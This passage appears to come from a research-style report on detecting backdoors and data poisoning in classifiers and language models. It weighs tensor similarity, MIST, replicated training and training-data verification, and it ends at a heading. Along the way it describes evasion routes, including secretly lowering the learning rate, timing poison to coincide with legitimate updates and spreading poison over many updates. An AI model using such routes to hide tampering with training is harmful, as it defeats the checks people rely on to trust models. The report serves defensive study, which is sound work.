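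A company that wanted to use tensor similarity would therefore have to choose its architecture for the purpose, and the question is how much performance it would give up. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear networks with ReLU networks on house numbers:

| Hidden layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A purely linear model reached 23%, so the multiplications provide nearly all the benefit that ReLU does. The remaining gap of about two percentage points might widen with more training, since Dooms and colleagues found that extra passes through the data helped the ReLU networks but did not always help the bilinear ones.

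Language models show a similar gap. Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear feed-forward layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear version. But bilinear layers run faster, and with equal training time the loss was 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU. These models kept softmax attention, so the full networks were not polynomials.

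In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) also replaced the attention. Bilinear attention computes two sets of attention scores, each a polynomial, and multiplies them together instead of applying softmax. In models with about 500 million parameters, the version with both replacements needed about 4% more batches of web text to reach the same loss. Nearly all of the increase came from the attention, and swapping SwiGLU for bilinear layers made almost no difference.

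Riggs puts the true figure anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, and several details of the experiments support a range that wide. The bilinear-attention models had 10% more parameters. Softmax attention ran much faster because it had specially optimised code, but Riggs ignored this difference by assuming equal time per step. In an earlier run at the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings that other people had tuned for softmax at that size. The larger models also normalise some of the values inside the attention in a way that isn't polynomial, so an exact comparison doesn't fully apply even to them. And 500 million parameters is small for a language model, so the result doesn't establish the performance difference at the sizes companies deploy.

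Converting an existing model might avoid the need to train a new one from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, before the survey said that obtaining bilinear feed-forward layers requires training from scratch. The swish function in TinyLlama's feed-forward layers has a setting, β, that controls how curved it is. At β = 0 the function is a straight line, which makes the layers bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training and then trained on another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

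Even a perfect conversion of this kind would leave softmax in the attention layers, so a defender could compare only the feed-forward layers. Conversion also requires substantial retraining. If a defender converted both a trusted model and a suspect one, the retraining might weaken the backdoor or add differences of its own. A low similarity score would therefore be weak evidence about the update the defender wanted to check.

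## The poisoned house-number experiment

To test tensor similarity on a real backdoor, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a classifier of house numbers and measured the resulting change in five ways.

### The network and the attack

The experiment used greyscale images from SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View, with about 73,000 for training and 26,000 for validation. The network has a linear layer that turns the pixels into 128 numbers, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden units, and a second linear layer that produces a score for each digit. It is tiny, with about 230,000 weights at SVHN's standard image size of 32 × 32 pixels.

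Training ran in stages of 20 passes through the data, with batches of 248 pictures, or about 5,900 steps per stage. The learning rate started each stage at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. The researchers used a weight decay of 0.5, which steadily shrinks weights unless fitting the data keeps them large. Once the network had learned to read house numbers, they added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the pictures (about 7,300), labelled all of those pictures as 9, and continued training.

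The poisoned model labelled 96% of pictures with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged and conclude that standard performance figures don't reveal the attack. But the poisoning could have lowered accuracy by two to four percentage points, since the same kind of network reached 83% to 85% on validation pictures at every stage of their separate experiment on adding and removing digits. A company that kept records might have noticed, though a drop that small could have many causes other than an attack.

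Because the network has no biases or normalisation, its score for each digit is a pure quadratic in the pixel values. Let p stand for the pixels under the diamond and r for the rest of the picture. The score for 9 is then

score = r · (A_rr r) + 2 r · (A_rp p) + p · (A_pp p)

where A_rr, A_rp and A_pp are the blocks of the symmetrised grid for 9 that pair the rest of the picture with itself, the rest with the patch, and the patch with itself. On triggered pictures p is always the same, so the final term is a fixed bonus for 9, which training can raise. (If the pixel value for black is 0, there is no bonus, and the network has to recognise the diamond by the brightness that is missing.)

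But these coefficients also affect clean pictures, because the corner of a street photograph may contain brickwork or part of the next digit, while the corner of Gu and colleagues' handwritten digits was always dark. So this backdoor can't be confined to terms that are 0 on clean data, and it will probably change the clean outputs a little.

### Five scores for one backdoor

The researchers compared every pair of saved checkpoints and summarized each grid of similarities with a Δ score. To calculate Δ, they divided the checkpoints into those saved before the poisoning and those saved after it, then subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them. A Δ of 0 means that checkpoints are, on average, as similar to those in the other group as to those in their own. A Δ of 1 could mean, for example, that similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between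 the groups.

| What the researchers compared | Δ | What a defender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 | Clean pictures |
| Raw weights (matrix cosine) | 0.15 | Both sets of weights |
| Whole functions (tensor similarity) | 0.24 | Both sets of weights, in a network made of multiplicative layers |
| The function for digit 9 (tensor slice) | 0.43 | The same, plus the target class |
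| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 | The trigger |

The scores of 0.43 and 0.62 therefore depend on information a defender would be trying to find out. All five also depend on knowing when the poisoning began.

The researchers acknowledge that choosing the slice for 9 in advance would be cheating. They think a defender could instead work out which parts of the tensor account for the change, which here would mostly be those for 9. But the backdoor also affected digit 4, which they say is presumably because a 4 looks like a 9, so a defender who didn't know the answer might have suspected both digits. Checking ten slices also gives ten chances of a high score by luck, so it would be fairest to compare the highest score among the ten with the highest among the ten after a clean update.

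A rough calculation suggests that the change may not have been confined to 9. Suppose the ten slices start out equally long, and poisoned training adds a component to the slice for 9 at right angles to the original, leaving the other nine unchanged. If the checkpoints within each group are nearly identical, a Δ of 0.43 means that the old and new slices for 9 have a cosine of 0.57. The cosine between the whole tensors would then be 0.91, giving an overall Δ of 0.09, but the measured figure was 0.24. Either the slice for 9 was much longer than the others, or became so, or the other slices changed substantially too. Changes in the other slices would not be surprising, because lowering the other digits' scores also favours 9, and 20 more passes through the data would alter every slice somewhat even without poison.

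The fairest comparison for tensor similarity is the matrix cosine, which also needs only the two sets of weights and works on any architecture. The researchers call its shift weak and object that it gives a single number, which doesn't show which output is responsible, though elsewhere they have called it "not a bad baseline". They computed a per-class version in the experiment on adding and removing digits, where its signal was much weaker than that of the tensor slice. For the backdoor, they report neither that figure nor how much the clean outputs for 9 alone changed, so the 0.43 has no direct counterpart among the other measures.

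The clean outputs contained one possible sign of the poisoning. Clean accuracy dipped at the first checkpoint after the poisoning began, which left a stripe across the grid because that checkpoint was less like all the others. Δ is badly suited to detecting such a brief disturbance. If each group has ten checkpoints and the odd one is equally unlike all the rest, it lowers both averages and makes Δ a tenth smaller. A defender could have seen the dip by plotting accuracy over time, without measuring similarity. The poisoning may not have caused the dip, since the learning rate jumped back to 0.001 at the start of the stage, and that alone can temporarily reduce accuracy.

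### Is 0.24 better than 0.15?

The Δ for tensor similarity was 60% larger than for the matrix cosine (0.24 versus 0.15), but this ratio depends on the scale, so it doesn't show that tensor similarity was 60% better at detecting the backdoor. If the checkpoints within each group are nearly identical, the two values correspond to angles of about 41° and 32° between the groups, and the first angle is only about a quarter larger than the second.

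Δ also depends on which checkpoints go into the two groups. Suppose each group has four checkpoints, with similarities of 0.98 within a group and 0.75 across groups, so that Δ is 0.23. If one of the earlier four is an untrained network with a similarity of 0 to everything else, Δ falls to 0.17, although the backdoor is the same. The researchers' grids begin with an untrained network, and the published definition of Δ leaves unclear whether that network belongs to the earlier group.

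Scores for outputs have a limited range on clean pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains that two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, because at least one of them must be wrong each time they do. If each is wrong on 19% of the test pictures, they can disagree on at most 38%. This limit doesn't apply to triggered pictures, where the earlier model usually outputs the true digit and the poisoned one nearly always outputs 9. The researchers measured cosines instead of disagreements, but good accuracy tends to keep cosines high. The gap between 0.09 and 0.62 partly reflects this difference in range. Even a backdoor that changes most of the answers on triggered pictures scores well below 1.

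Tensor similarity may also produce a higher Δ than the matrix cosine for any update, including a clean one. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) show in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* that relative changes in different layers can multiply. If f(x) = a · b · x and both a and b grow by 10%, the output grows by 21%. In the house-number network, every coefficient is a sum of products of six weights, two from the first linear layer and one each from L, R, D and the last layer. If all six grow by 10%, their product grows by 77%. Uniform growth doesn't affect a cosine, but changes of direction can compound similarly.

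Weight decay can also produce a similar pattern in clean training. With these settings, a weight unaffected by the data would shrink to about a quarter of its size in one stage, assuming that the learning rate falls nearly to zero by the end. Decay would most affect the coefficients that matter little for clean pictures. Tensor similarity could therefore fall while the outputs on clean pictures stayed almost the same, as one would expect from a backdoor. The effect may have been small here, because the first stage presumably used the same decay and may have left little to shrink, but it's hard to know without a clean run.

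To judge a measure's power to detect a backdoor, a defender needs to know how far the poisoned update stands out from clean ones:

(Δ after poisoning − average Δ after clean updates) / (standard deviation of Δ after clean updates)

Suppose, as an invented example, that clean updates give the matrix cosine an average Δ of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and tensor similarity an average of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The backdoor's Δ of 0.15 on the matrix cosine is then five standard deviations above the clean average, while its 0.24 on tensor similarity is only one and a half above. The matrix cosine would be a much better detector despite its lower score. Other equally plausible numbers would make tensor similarity clearly better.

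### What the experiment leaves out

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report no Δ for further training on clean data after the first stage of this experiment. This is the most serious gap, and a slightly odd one, because their experiment on adding and removing digits included such a stage to separate the effect of restarting the learning rate from the effect of changing the data.

They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, no other triggers or target classes, no poisoning rate below 10% and no false positive rate. The five seeds mentioned in the paper are for the toy task of finding the second-largest of four numbers. All the poisoned checkpoints here seem to come from one run, so saving more of them wouldn't show how much Δ varies between runs. The researchers write that tensor similarity "flags" the backdoor, but they set no threshold for flagging an update.

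*BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, runs 12 attacks at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) on four datasets and four architectures. The house-number experiment tested only one attack, at the top of that range. At 0.1%, only about 73 of its training pictures would have carried the diamond. If the attack still worked, it might well leave a fainter trace. Fields and colleagues found that a backdoor's signature in the target class's weights tended to weaken as the share of poisoned data fell.

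Another useful control would be to add the diamond to the same number of pictures but keep their correct labels. If Δ rose just as much, tensor similarity would be responding to a new shape in the data, or to more training, rather than to the backdoor.

These runs would take little compute because the network is so small. A researcher could take the clean model and continue training it 19 times on clean data, in different random orders, and once on poisoned data. If poisoning made no difference to Δ, the poisoned run would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Repeating this test for all the measures, and then at lower poisoning rates, would show the rate at which each measure stops detecting the poisoning.

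Tensor similarity detected a change in a trained network without using any pictures, and the change was larger in the slice for the attacked digit than in the tensor as a whole. The researchers present the experiment more as evidence that one can calculate a network's behaviour on unusual inputs from its weights, and as a check that their code works, than as a case for using tensor similarity against backdoors. The result supports those claims fairly well, but it is weak evidence that a defender could tell this update from a harmless one.

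### The language-model experiment

The same paper applies tensor similarity to a small language model, and readers could easily take this as a sign that the backdoor result extends to transformers. The model has two layers of bilinear attention with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It has about 2.9 million weights, 2.1 million of them in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The researchers trained it for five hours on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They saved 101 checkpoints, spaced logarithmically, so most come from early in training.

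Each bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5, so two in succession can reach degree 25. Comparing such functions from their weights is impressive, even though the recursion's symmetrisation is incomplete.

The researchers checked whether the model was still learning by tracking how well it completed the most common token sequences in its training data, relative to sequences in held-out text. This ratio kept changing for most of training, which makes it plausible that the later checkpoints differ. But the ratio is not evidence about backdoors, because nobody poisoned the model, so it has no trigger, target output or moment when a backdoor was inserted.

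The checkpoints also range from random weights to a trained model, so many of them differ far more than the versions before and after a routine update would. To test detection, a researcher would have to poison the training text from a known step onwards and compare the result with a model trained on clean text from the same checkpoint.

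## Telling a poisoned update from an ordinary one, and finding which update it was

A drop in similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline from clean updates, and the house-number backdoor experiment had none. Pasini and colleagues propose a method called MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking) that starts by building such a baseline.

### Measuring the normal amount of change

MIST works on classifiers and compares pre-activations, the values that a layer's neurons pass to ReLU or a similar function. It goes as follows:

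1. Split the trusted training data at random into two halves. Train a network from scratch on one half, then fine-tune it on the other. This imitates a clean update and produces a "before" and an "after" network.
2. Run both networks on clean test pictures. For each class, collect the pre-activations in the last convolutional layer on all the pictures that the network assigns to that class.
3. Scale these values to lie between −1 and 1, divide that range into bins, and work out what share of the values falls into each bin. The result is a histogram, which Pasini and colleagues call a spectrum.
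4. For each class, measure the distance between the two histograms (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). Ten classes give a row of ten distances.
5. Repeat all this for 15 random splits, which gives 15 rows describing normal change.
6. Compute the same kind of row for the real old and new models, and measure how unusual it is compared with the 15.

With four bins, for example, a change from (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) is a distance of 0.14.

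The last step uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the row for the real update and μ is the average clean row. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the distance for each class varies between clean updates and which classes vary together.

Suppose there are only two classes. Clean updates change each histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two changes have a correlation of 0.9. An update that changes both histograms by 0.14 is two standard deviations above average on each, but a large change in one normally accompanies a large change in the other, so D² is only 4.2. An update that changes one by 0.14 and the other by 0.06 is also two standard deviations from average on each, but clean updates hardly ever produce that combination, so D² is 80. MIST's threshold for two classes would be 13.8, so it would flag only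 the second update. Flagging such uneven changes should help detect backdoors that mainly affect one class.

If clean rows follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of that chi-squared distribution, which is about 29.6 for ten classes, so in theory only one clean update in a thousand exceeds it.

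That rate isn't guaranteed in practice, because 15 simulated updates are too few to estimate how ten classes vary together, let alone 43. If MIST used the measured covariances without correction, more than half of clean updates would exceed the ten-class threshold, by the standard formula for small samples. MIST instead uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the covariances towards a simpler pattern in which all classes vary equally and independently. This makes D² more stable, but the actual false-alarm rate has to be measured by experiment.

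### Why clean pictures are enough

MIST uses only clean pictures, on which a good backdoor hardly changes a network's answers. It can still work because it reads the network's internal values, which can change while the answers stay the same. Suppose a neuron in a simple ReLU layer has a pre-activation of −0.2 on some clean picture before an update and −0.6 after it. ReLU turns both into zero, so the change doesn't affect later layers, but the value may have moved to a different bin.

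Poisoned training may cause such shifts because a neuron that helps detect the trigger should stay well below zero on clean pictures. Otherwise it would push them towards the attacker's class. This is only a possible explanation, because Pasini and colleagues measured the shift without tracing it to particular neurons.

A single histogram of a whole layer's values also ignores the order of the neurons, so it stays the same when they are reordered as in a weight-space symmetry. But it would stay the same too if two neurons swapped values and the next layer didn't adjust, even though the network would then behave differently.

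MIST's baseline may contribute as much to its success as the pre-activations do. Berta and colleagues detected most poisoned models from their outputs on clean pictures, once they knew how much clean models differed from each other. Pasini and colleagues didn't apply their calibration to outputs, so it's unclear how much the pre-activations add.

### How well MIST works

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers, German traffic signs and CelebA, which contains celebrities' faces. CelebA has labels for attributes instead of classes, so the researchers combined three attributes (heavy make-up, slightly open mouth and smiling) into eight classes.

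For each dataset, they made ten clean updates and ten poisoned updates with each of eight attacks. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, SSBA, TrojanNN, WaNet, Input-Aware, Refool and SIG. Input-Aware varies its trigger from picture to picture, Refool adds what looks like a reflection, and SIG overlays a faint wave pattern.

In a second test, the model went through an additional clean update before the one that MIST had to classify. MIST still used its original baseline.

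| Dataset | Poisoned updates detected | Clean updates flagged | Detected, with an extra clean update first | Clean updates flagged, with an extra clean update first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

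(The published table for the second test has its column headings in the wrong order. These counts follow the reading that fits its accuracy figures.)

After a single update, MIST detected 89% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The published accuracy is 0.95 because it weights clean and poisoned updates equally. CelebA was the hardest dataset, where MIST missed half of the WaNet backdoors. Pasini and colleagues suggest that CelebA's pictures vary so much that both training and poisoning are harder.

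SIG was the hardest attack to detect, at 30 of 40. In its original form it is a clean-label attack, so the network never has to learn a wrong label, which may be why it leaves a fainter trace.

The researchers ran three other detectors on the same models. Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 0.64 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 40 clean models. ABS had an accuracy of 0.73 and wrongly flagged 3, and FeatuRE, which searches for triggers among a network's internal features, had an accuracy of 0.75 and wrongly flagged 6. MIST did worse than the best of them in only one of the 32 combinations of dataset and attack, WaNet on CelebA. But all three inspect one model at a time, so the results are better evidence for the value of having a trusted earlier version than for the value of using histograms.

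The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it was measured on few clean models. Each detector's false alarms are the same for every attack on a given dataset, so the researchers evidently reused the same ten clean models for each dataset, 40 in all. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 7%, all 40 would pass about one time in twenty.

In the second test, average accuracy fell to 0.89. MIST detected 297 of 320 backdoors, up from 286 in the first test, but it also flagged 6 of the 40 clean updates (15%). Pasini and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the model drifting away from the original reference, and suggest recomputing the baseline whenever new clean data becomes available. They call this a multi-step test, but it involves only one more update than the first, and they leave open the effect of a long series of updates.

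A false-alarm rate of 15% would be a serious problem for a company that is rarely attacked. If one update in a hundred is poisoned and MIST detects 93% of those, about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false, and the company would have to investigate them or learn to ignore them.

Building the baseline also takes roughly as much compute as 15 full training runs, because it requires fifteen rounds of training on one half of the data and fine-tuning on the other. That is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The simulated updates must resemble the real one, because the Mahalanobis distance counts unusually small changes as well as large ones. A clean update at a lower learning rate could therefore trigger an alarm.

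The experiments also leave out ordinary updates that change the task. Pasini and colleagues assume that new data resembles the old, but companies often retrain a model because they need it to recognise a new class or handle new kinds of picture.

### Honest updates can cause large changes

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested updates of this kind in their experiment on adding and removing digits. Between adding the digit 9 and removing it, they ran a control stage in which they only continued training on all ten digits.

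They compared the checkpoints with the model at the end of the stage that added the digit 9. Tensor similarity, CKA on the logits and the matrix cosine all rose as training added digits, fell when 9 was removed from the data, and recovered when it was restored. The fall and recovery were clearest in tensor similarity.

Almost all of the drop in tensor similarity came from the slice for 9, and each other digit's slice changed when that digit entered the data.

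Every stage restarts the learning rate, and larger training steps can move the weights a long way by themselves. The control stage restarts the rate without changing the data. In the grid for the 9 slice, its checkpoints fall in the same block as those from the stages that added and restored 9. The edges in that grid therefore probably came from the changes of data, since a restart alone was not enough to produce them. But there was only one control stage, in one run, and the paper doesn't report how far the network moved during it, so this control can't replace the repeated clean updates that MIST uses.

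None of these updates was poisoned, yet the slice for 9 turned by almost 90 degrees when that digit was added to the data. If the checkpoints within each group were similar to each other, this turn would give a Δ score close to 1, compared with 0.43 for the same slice after poisoning. A threshold low enough to flag the backdoor would then also flag the update that added 9.

A defender can do better by considering what the update was for. If a company added pictures of 9s, it should expect the slice for 9 to change. If it added only more 4s and the slice for 9 changes most, it should inspect the new data. An attacker who knows the company's plans could evade this check by targeting a class already due for a legitimate change.

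### Finding the change in a series of checkpoints

A defender who doesn't know when a change happened can split the series at every point, compute the Δ score for each split and keep the highest. This is a simple form of change-point detection.

Suppose there are five checkpoints, and something happened between the third and the fourth. Any two of checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.95, as do 4 and 5, while the similarity between the two groups is 0.70. Splitting after checkpoint 3 gives Δ = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Splitting after checkpoint 2 puts checkpoint 3 in the wrong group, so the average similarity is 0.825 within the groups and 0.783 across them, and Δ is only about 0.04.

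Steady drift raises Δ too. If the similarity between two of the five checkpoints is 1 − 0.1 × the number of updates between them, a split after checkpoint 3 gives a Δ of 0.125, although nothing in particular happened there. The table shows every split in both cases:

| Split after checkpoint | Δ with a sudden change after 3 | Δ with steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
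| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Every series has a highest Δ, so finding one doesn't prove that anything happened. The shape of the results is more informative, because a sudden change gives one tall peak while steady drift gives a low hump in the middle of the series. The similarities between neighbouring checkpoints also help. They are 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95 for the sudden change, and 0.9 throughout for the drift. However, comparing only neighbours can give a misleading result when a disturbance soon reverses, whereas Δ mainly responds to changes that last.

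Trying many splits also makes a high score by luck more likely. To allow for this, a defender with records of clean training runs can apply the same search to them and compare the highest Δ in the suspect series with the highest in each clean one. Another option is to measure how similarity normally falls with the number of updates and subtract the expected similarity from each entry in the grid. In the drift example, this would leave zeros everywhere.

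### Spacing, restarts and slow poisoning

Even a perfect split can only place a change between two checkpoints. The small language model's 101 checkpoints, for example, were spaced logarithmically, which left wide gaps late in training. If the first was at step 1 of 20,000, the last two were nearly 1,900 steps apart, and the model trained on about 370 million tokens between them. Evenly spaced checkpoints would suit a defender better, since poison can arrive late in training as easily as early.

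More frequent checkpoints narrow the interval, but they also divide the change into smaller pieces. If a network needs several passes through poisoned data to learn a backdoor, as it may, the edge in the grid becomes a slope. The start of the slope is then a better guide to when the poison arrived than the split with the highest Δ, which tends to fall somewhere in the middle of the slope.

Learning-rate restarts make dating a backdoor harder because they often coincide with new data. A company that fine-tunes its model every month typically raises the learning rate at the start of each round, which is also when any poisoned examples would arrive. The company can copy the control stage from the digit experiment by fine-tuning the previous checkpoint on trusted data with the same learning-rate schedule. Any change that also appears in this control run is probably not due to the new data.

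A patient attacker could spread the poison over many updates so that the whole series resembles steady drift. No split would then stand out, but adding up evidence from several updates can still reveal the attack. Suppose clean updates have an average score of 1 on some measure of change, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the poison adds 0.2 to each. In a single update, an excess of one standard deviation is unremarkable. Over nine updates the excess adds up to 1.8. If the updates vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is only 0.6, so the total is three standard deviations above the average for clean updates.

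This works only if the defender knows the clean average accurately. If the true average were 1.2 instead of 1, nine clean updates would produce the same apparent excess. Even a correct alarm would show only that the poisoning began somewhere in the last nine updates.

Finding which update inserted the backdoor is far easier once the defender has the trigger, for example from trigger inversion. The defender can then run every saved checkpoint on inputs with the trigger and see when the attack success rate rises. A backdoor that later training weakened would still show up in checkpoints saved before it faded.

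### Repeating one stretch of training

Similarity grids compare existing checkpoints, whereas the replicated training method of Jia and colleagues creates new ones by having several independent providers repeat the same short stretch of training. The providers all start from the same checkpoint, so their results share whatever it already contains, including any backdoor. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must lie in that stretch.

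Jia and colleagues checked this by starting some of the runs from a model that already had a backdoor. Their test gives each server a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if the server were honest, and flags those below 0.01 as malicious. Honest servers had an average p-value of 0.65 when they started from a backdoored model and 0.69 when they started from a clean one, so the test didn't flag them because of the inherited backdoor. Every malicious server had a p-value below 0.001. Over 15 experiments with 16 servers each, the test classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, which is the method's headline figure of 99.6%. Its one mistake was flagging an honest server.

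The customer chooses how long each stretch is. With shorter stretches, a divergence dates the fault more precisely, and honest servers' results stay closer together because random differences have less time to build up. Jia and colleagues mostly used 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, about five passes through the data, and honest and malicious models could still be told apart at 4,000. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.1, honest models varied so much that the method could no longer identify them as a group. Honest models also varied more in early training, which is when the single mistake occurred.

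They also compared ways of measuring the distance between models. Under the standard settings, both the cosine distance between raw weights and the methods that compare behaviour separated honest from malicious servers. Cosine distance became unreliable at learning rates below 0.01, so a malicious server could evade it by secretly lowering its own learning rate, which kept its weights close to the shared starting point. Zest and CKA still detected this attack because the small change in weights noticeably changed the model's behaviour. Aligning the units before comparing the weights made almost no difference, as expected for models that have only recently diverged.

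The statistical test needs about six honest servers regardless of the total, which is 75% of a group of eight but only 37.5% of a group of 16. Jia and colleagues could still identify one malicious server among three by giving each server the same job five times. This requires an honest majority, because a server that returns the same backdoored model five times forms a tight group of its own. Zest, their main distance measure, works only on classifiers. They tested one language task, sorting news articles by topic, and correctly classified all five servers.

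Replicated training can't detect poison in the customer's own data, but a company that suspects its data could adapt the method by repeating the update, leaving out a different supplier's data each time. If the unusual change disappears only when one supplier's data is missing, the company knows which data to inspect. This takes one extra training run per supplier, or several if the results vary a lot between runs, and it may fail if two suppliers' data contain the same poison.

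### Checking which data went into an update

Related methods check whether the trainer used the data it claims to have used between two checkpoints. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the developer records a hash of the data used between consecutive checkpoints, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. A verifier then picks some of the transitions between checkpoints, confirms that the data matches the hashes, and checks the training steps. Checking more transitions gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation.

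*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a later framework, proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over checkpoints and a list of the data used to produce each one. The verifier repeats the transitions between checkpoints where the weights changed most. This is a sensible way to catch a developer who skipped the training and invented the checkpoints, but it can miss a backdoor, which doesn't need a large update. No method of choosing which transitions to repeat had a formal security guarantee at that time.

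Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to make such checks cheap enough to apply to every stretch, so that the verifier repeats training only where something looks wrong. Their main test relies on memorisation. A language model tends to do slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it has never seen. They measure this for a passage d and a checkpoint W as

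M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.5 to 3.1. M then rises from −0.3 to 0.1, which suggests that, between the two checkpoints, the model trained on that passage.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, M for the data in each 1,000-step stretch was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that stretch, and then gradually declined. Published checkpoints of the Pythia language models showed the same pattern, more clearly in larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

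A verifier can find when a model was trained on known text by looking for the checkpoint where M jumps. Testing a random 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. If a trainer fabricated checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the jumps are missing.

The same measurements reveal omitted data. Suppose 10% of held-out passages have jumps below some level, but only 1% of passages that the model trained on do. If the trainer skipped half of the passages it listed for a stretch of training, about 5.5% of the listed passages would fall below that level (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%). Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate consistently distinguished stretches in which the trainer used all the listed passages from those in which it left out as little as 5%.

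Undeclared additions are a harder problem, and poisoned examples are usually of this kind. The verifier can't test the model's memory of text without having the text. Choi and colleagues look instead at how far the weights moved in each stretch. When they secretly added 50% more web text to one stretch, or 5% of computer code, the weight change spiked. Repeating the suspicious stretch with the declared data then confirmed the problem. The measure they use for this is

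error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average of (‖Ŵ − W₀‖, ‖W − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W is the reported checkpoint at the end and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. If both ended up at a distance of 10 from the start and 1 from each other, the error is 0.1. As with MIST, this number means little by itself, and the verifier sets the tolerance by repeating honest training several times.

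The additions in this experiment were large. A stretch of 1,000 steps contains about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the lowest in *BackdoorBench*, an attacker would alter about half a million tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. A trainer could also reduce the spike by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, or by removing as much data as it adds. The test for omissions could detect the removal, but only if the trainer removed enough data.

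If the trainer tampers with every stretch of training, no spike will stand out, but repeating a few random stretches will probably reveal the tampering. Repeating three of 18 stretches at random misses all the affected ones about one time in ten if nine were affected, and five times in six if only one was.

Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training examples from a hash of the whole dataset, to stop a trainer from searching for a different dataset that would explain the same checkpoints. Changing a single example produces an entirely different order, which would no longer match the pattern of memorisation.

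None of this shows that the declared data is clean. If a company unknowingly trains on poisoned examples and reports them accurately, a verifier will reproduce every stretch of training and find nothing wrong. But once somebody identifies a poisoned example, the verified record of the training order shows when the model first trained on it, and the company can return to the last checkpoint before that.

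## Reading weight changes in fine-tuned language models

Standard language models aren't polynomials, so a defender can't compare them with tensor similarity. But a fine-tuned model usually has a known base model whose weights still correspond to its own, which makes the difference between their weights, ΔW, meaningful. The defender can examine which inputs ΔW affects most, or what it adds to the network's activations, instead of reducing it to one number.

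### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar tries to name part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone. If training has taught a model to look out for a particular token, the matrices that read this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method needs the suspect model, its base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base, one of which serves as the reference. It works like this:

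1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time.
2. Run every token in the vocabulary through the base model and record what each layer receives. Do this after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the results. This gives a vector x for each token at each layer.
3. Multiply x by ΔW and measure the length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖. Average this over the matrices in a layer that read the same input.
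4. Compute the same score for every pair of the other clean fine-tunes. Then work out how many standard deviations the suspect's score lies above the clean average for that token.
5. Take each token's highest standardised score across the scanned layers. Return the token with the highest score of all, ignoring punctuation and anything shorter than three letters.

Suppose ΔW is [[0, 2], [0, 1]]. A token with x = (1, 0) scores 0 because ΔWx is (0, 0). A token with x = (0, 1) scores 2.24, the length of ΔWx = (2, 1).

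The second step is needed because each layer transforms a token before passing it on, so what later layers receive resembles the token's original embedding less and less. In a test on twelve models, Khilar recovered an exact trigger token from ten when using the neutral openings and from seven without any context. Preparing these vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse them for every suspect model with the same base model.

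### Why raw scores mislead

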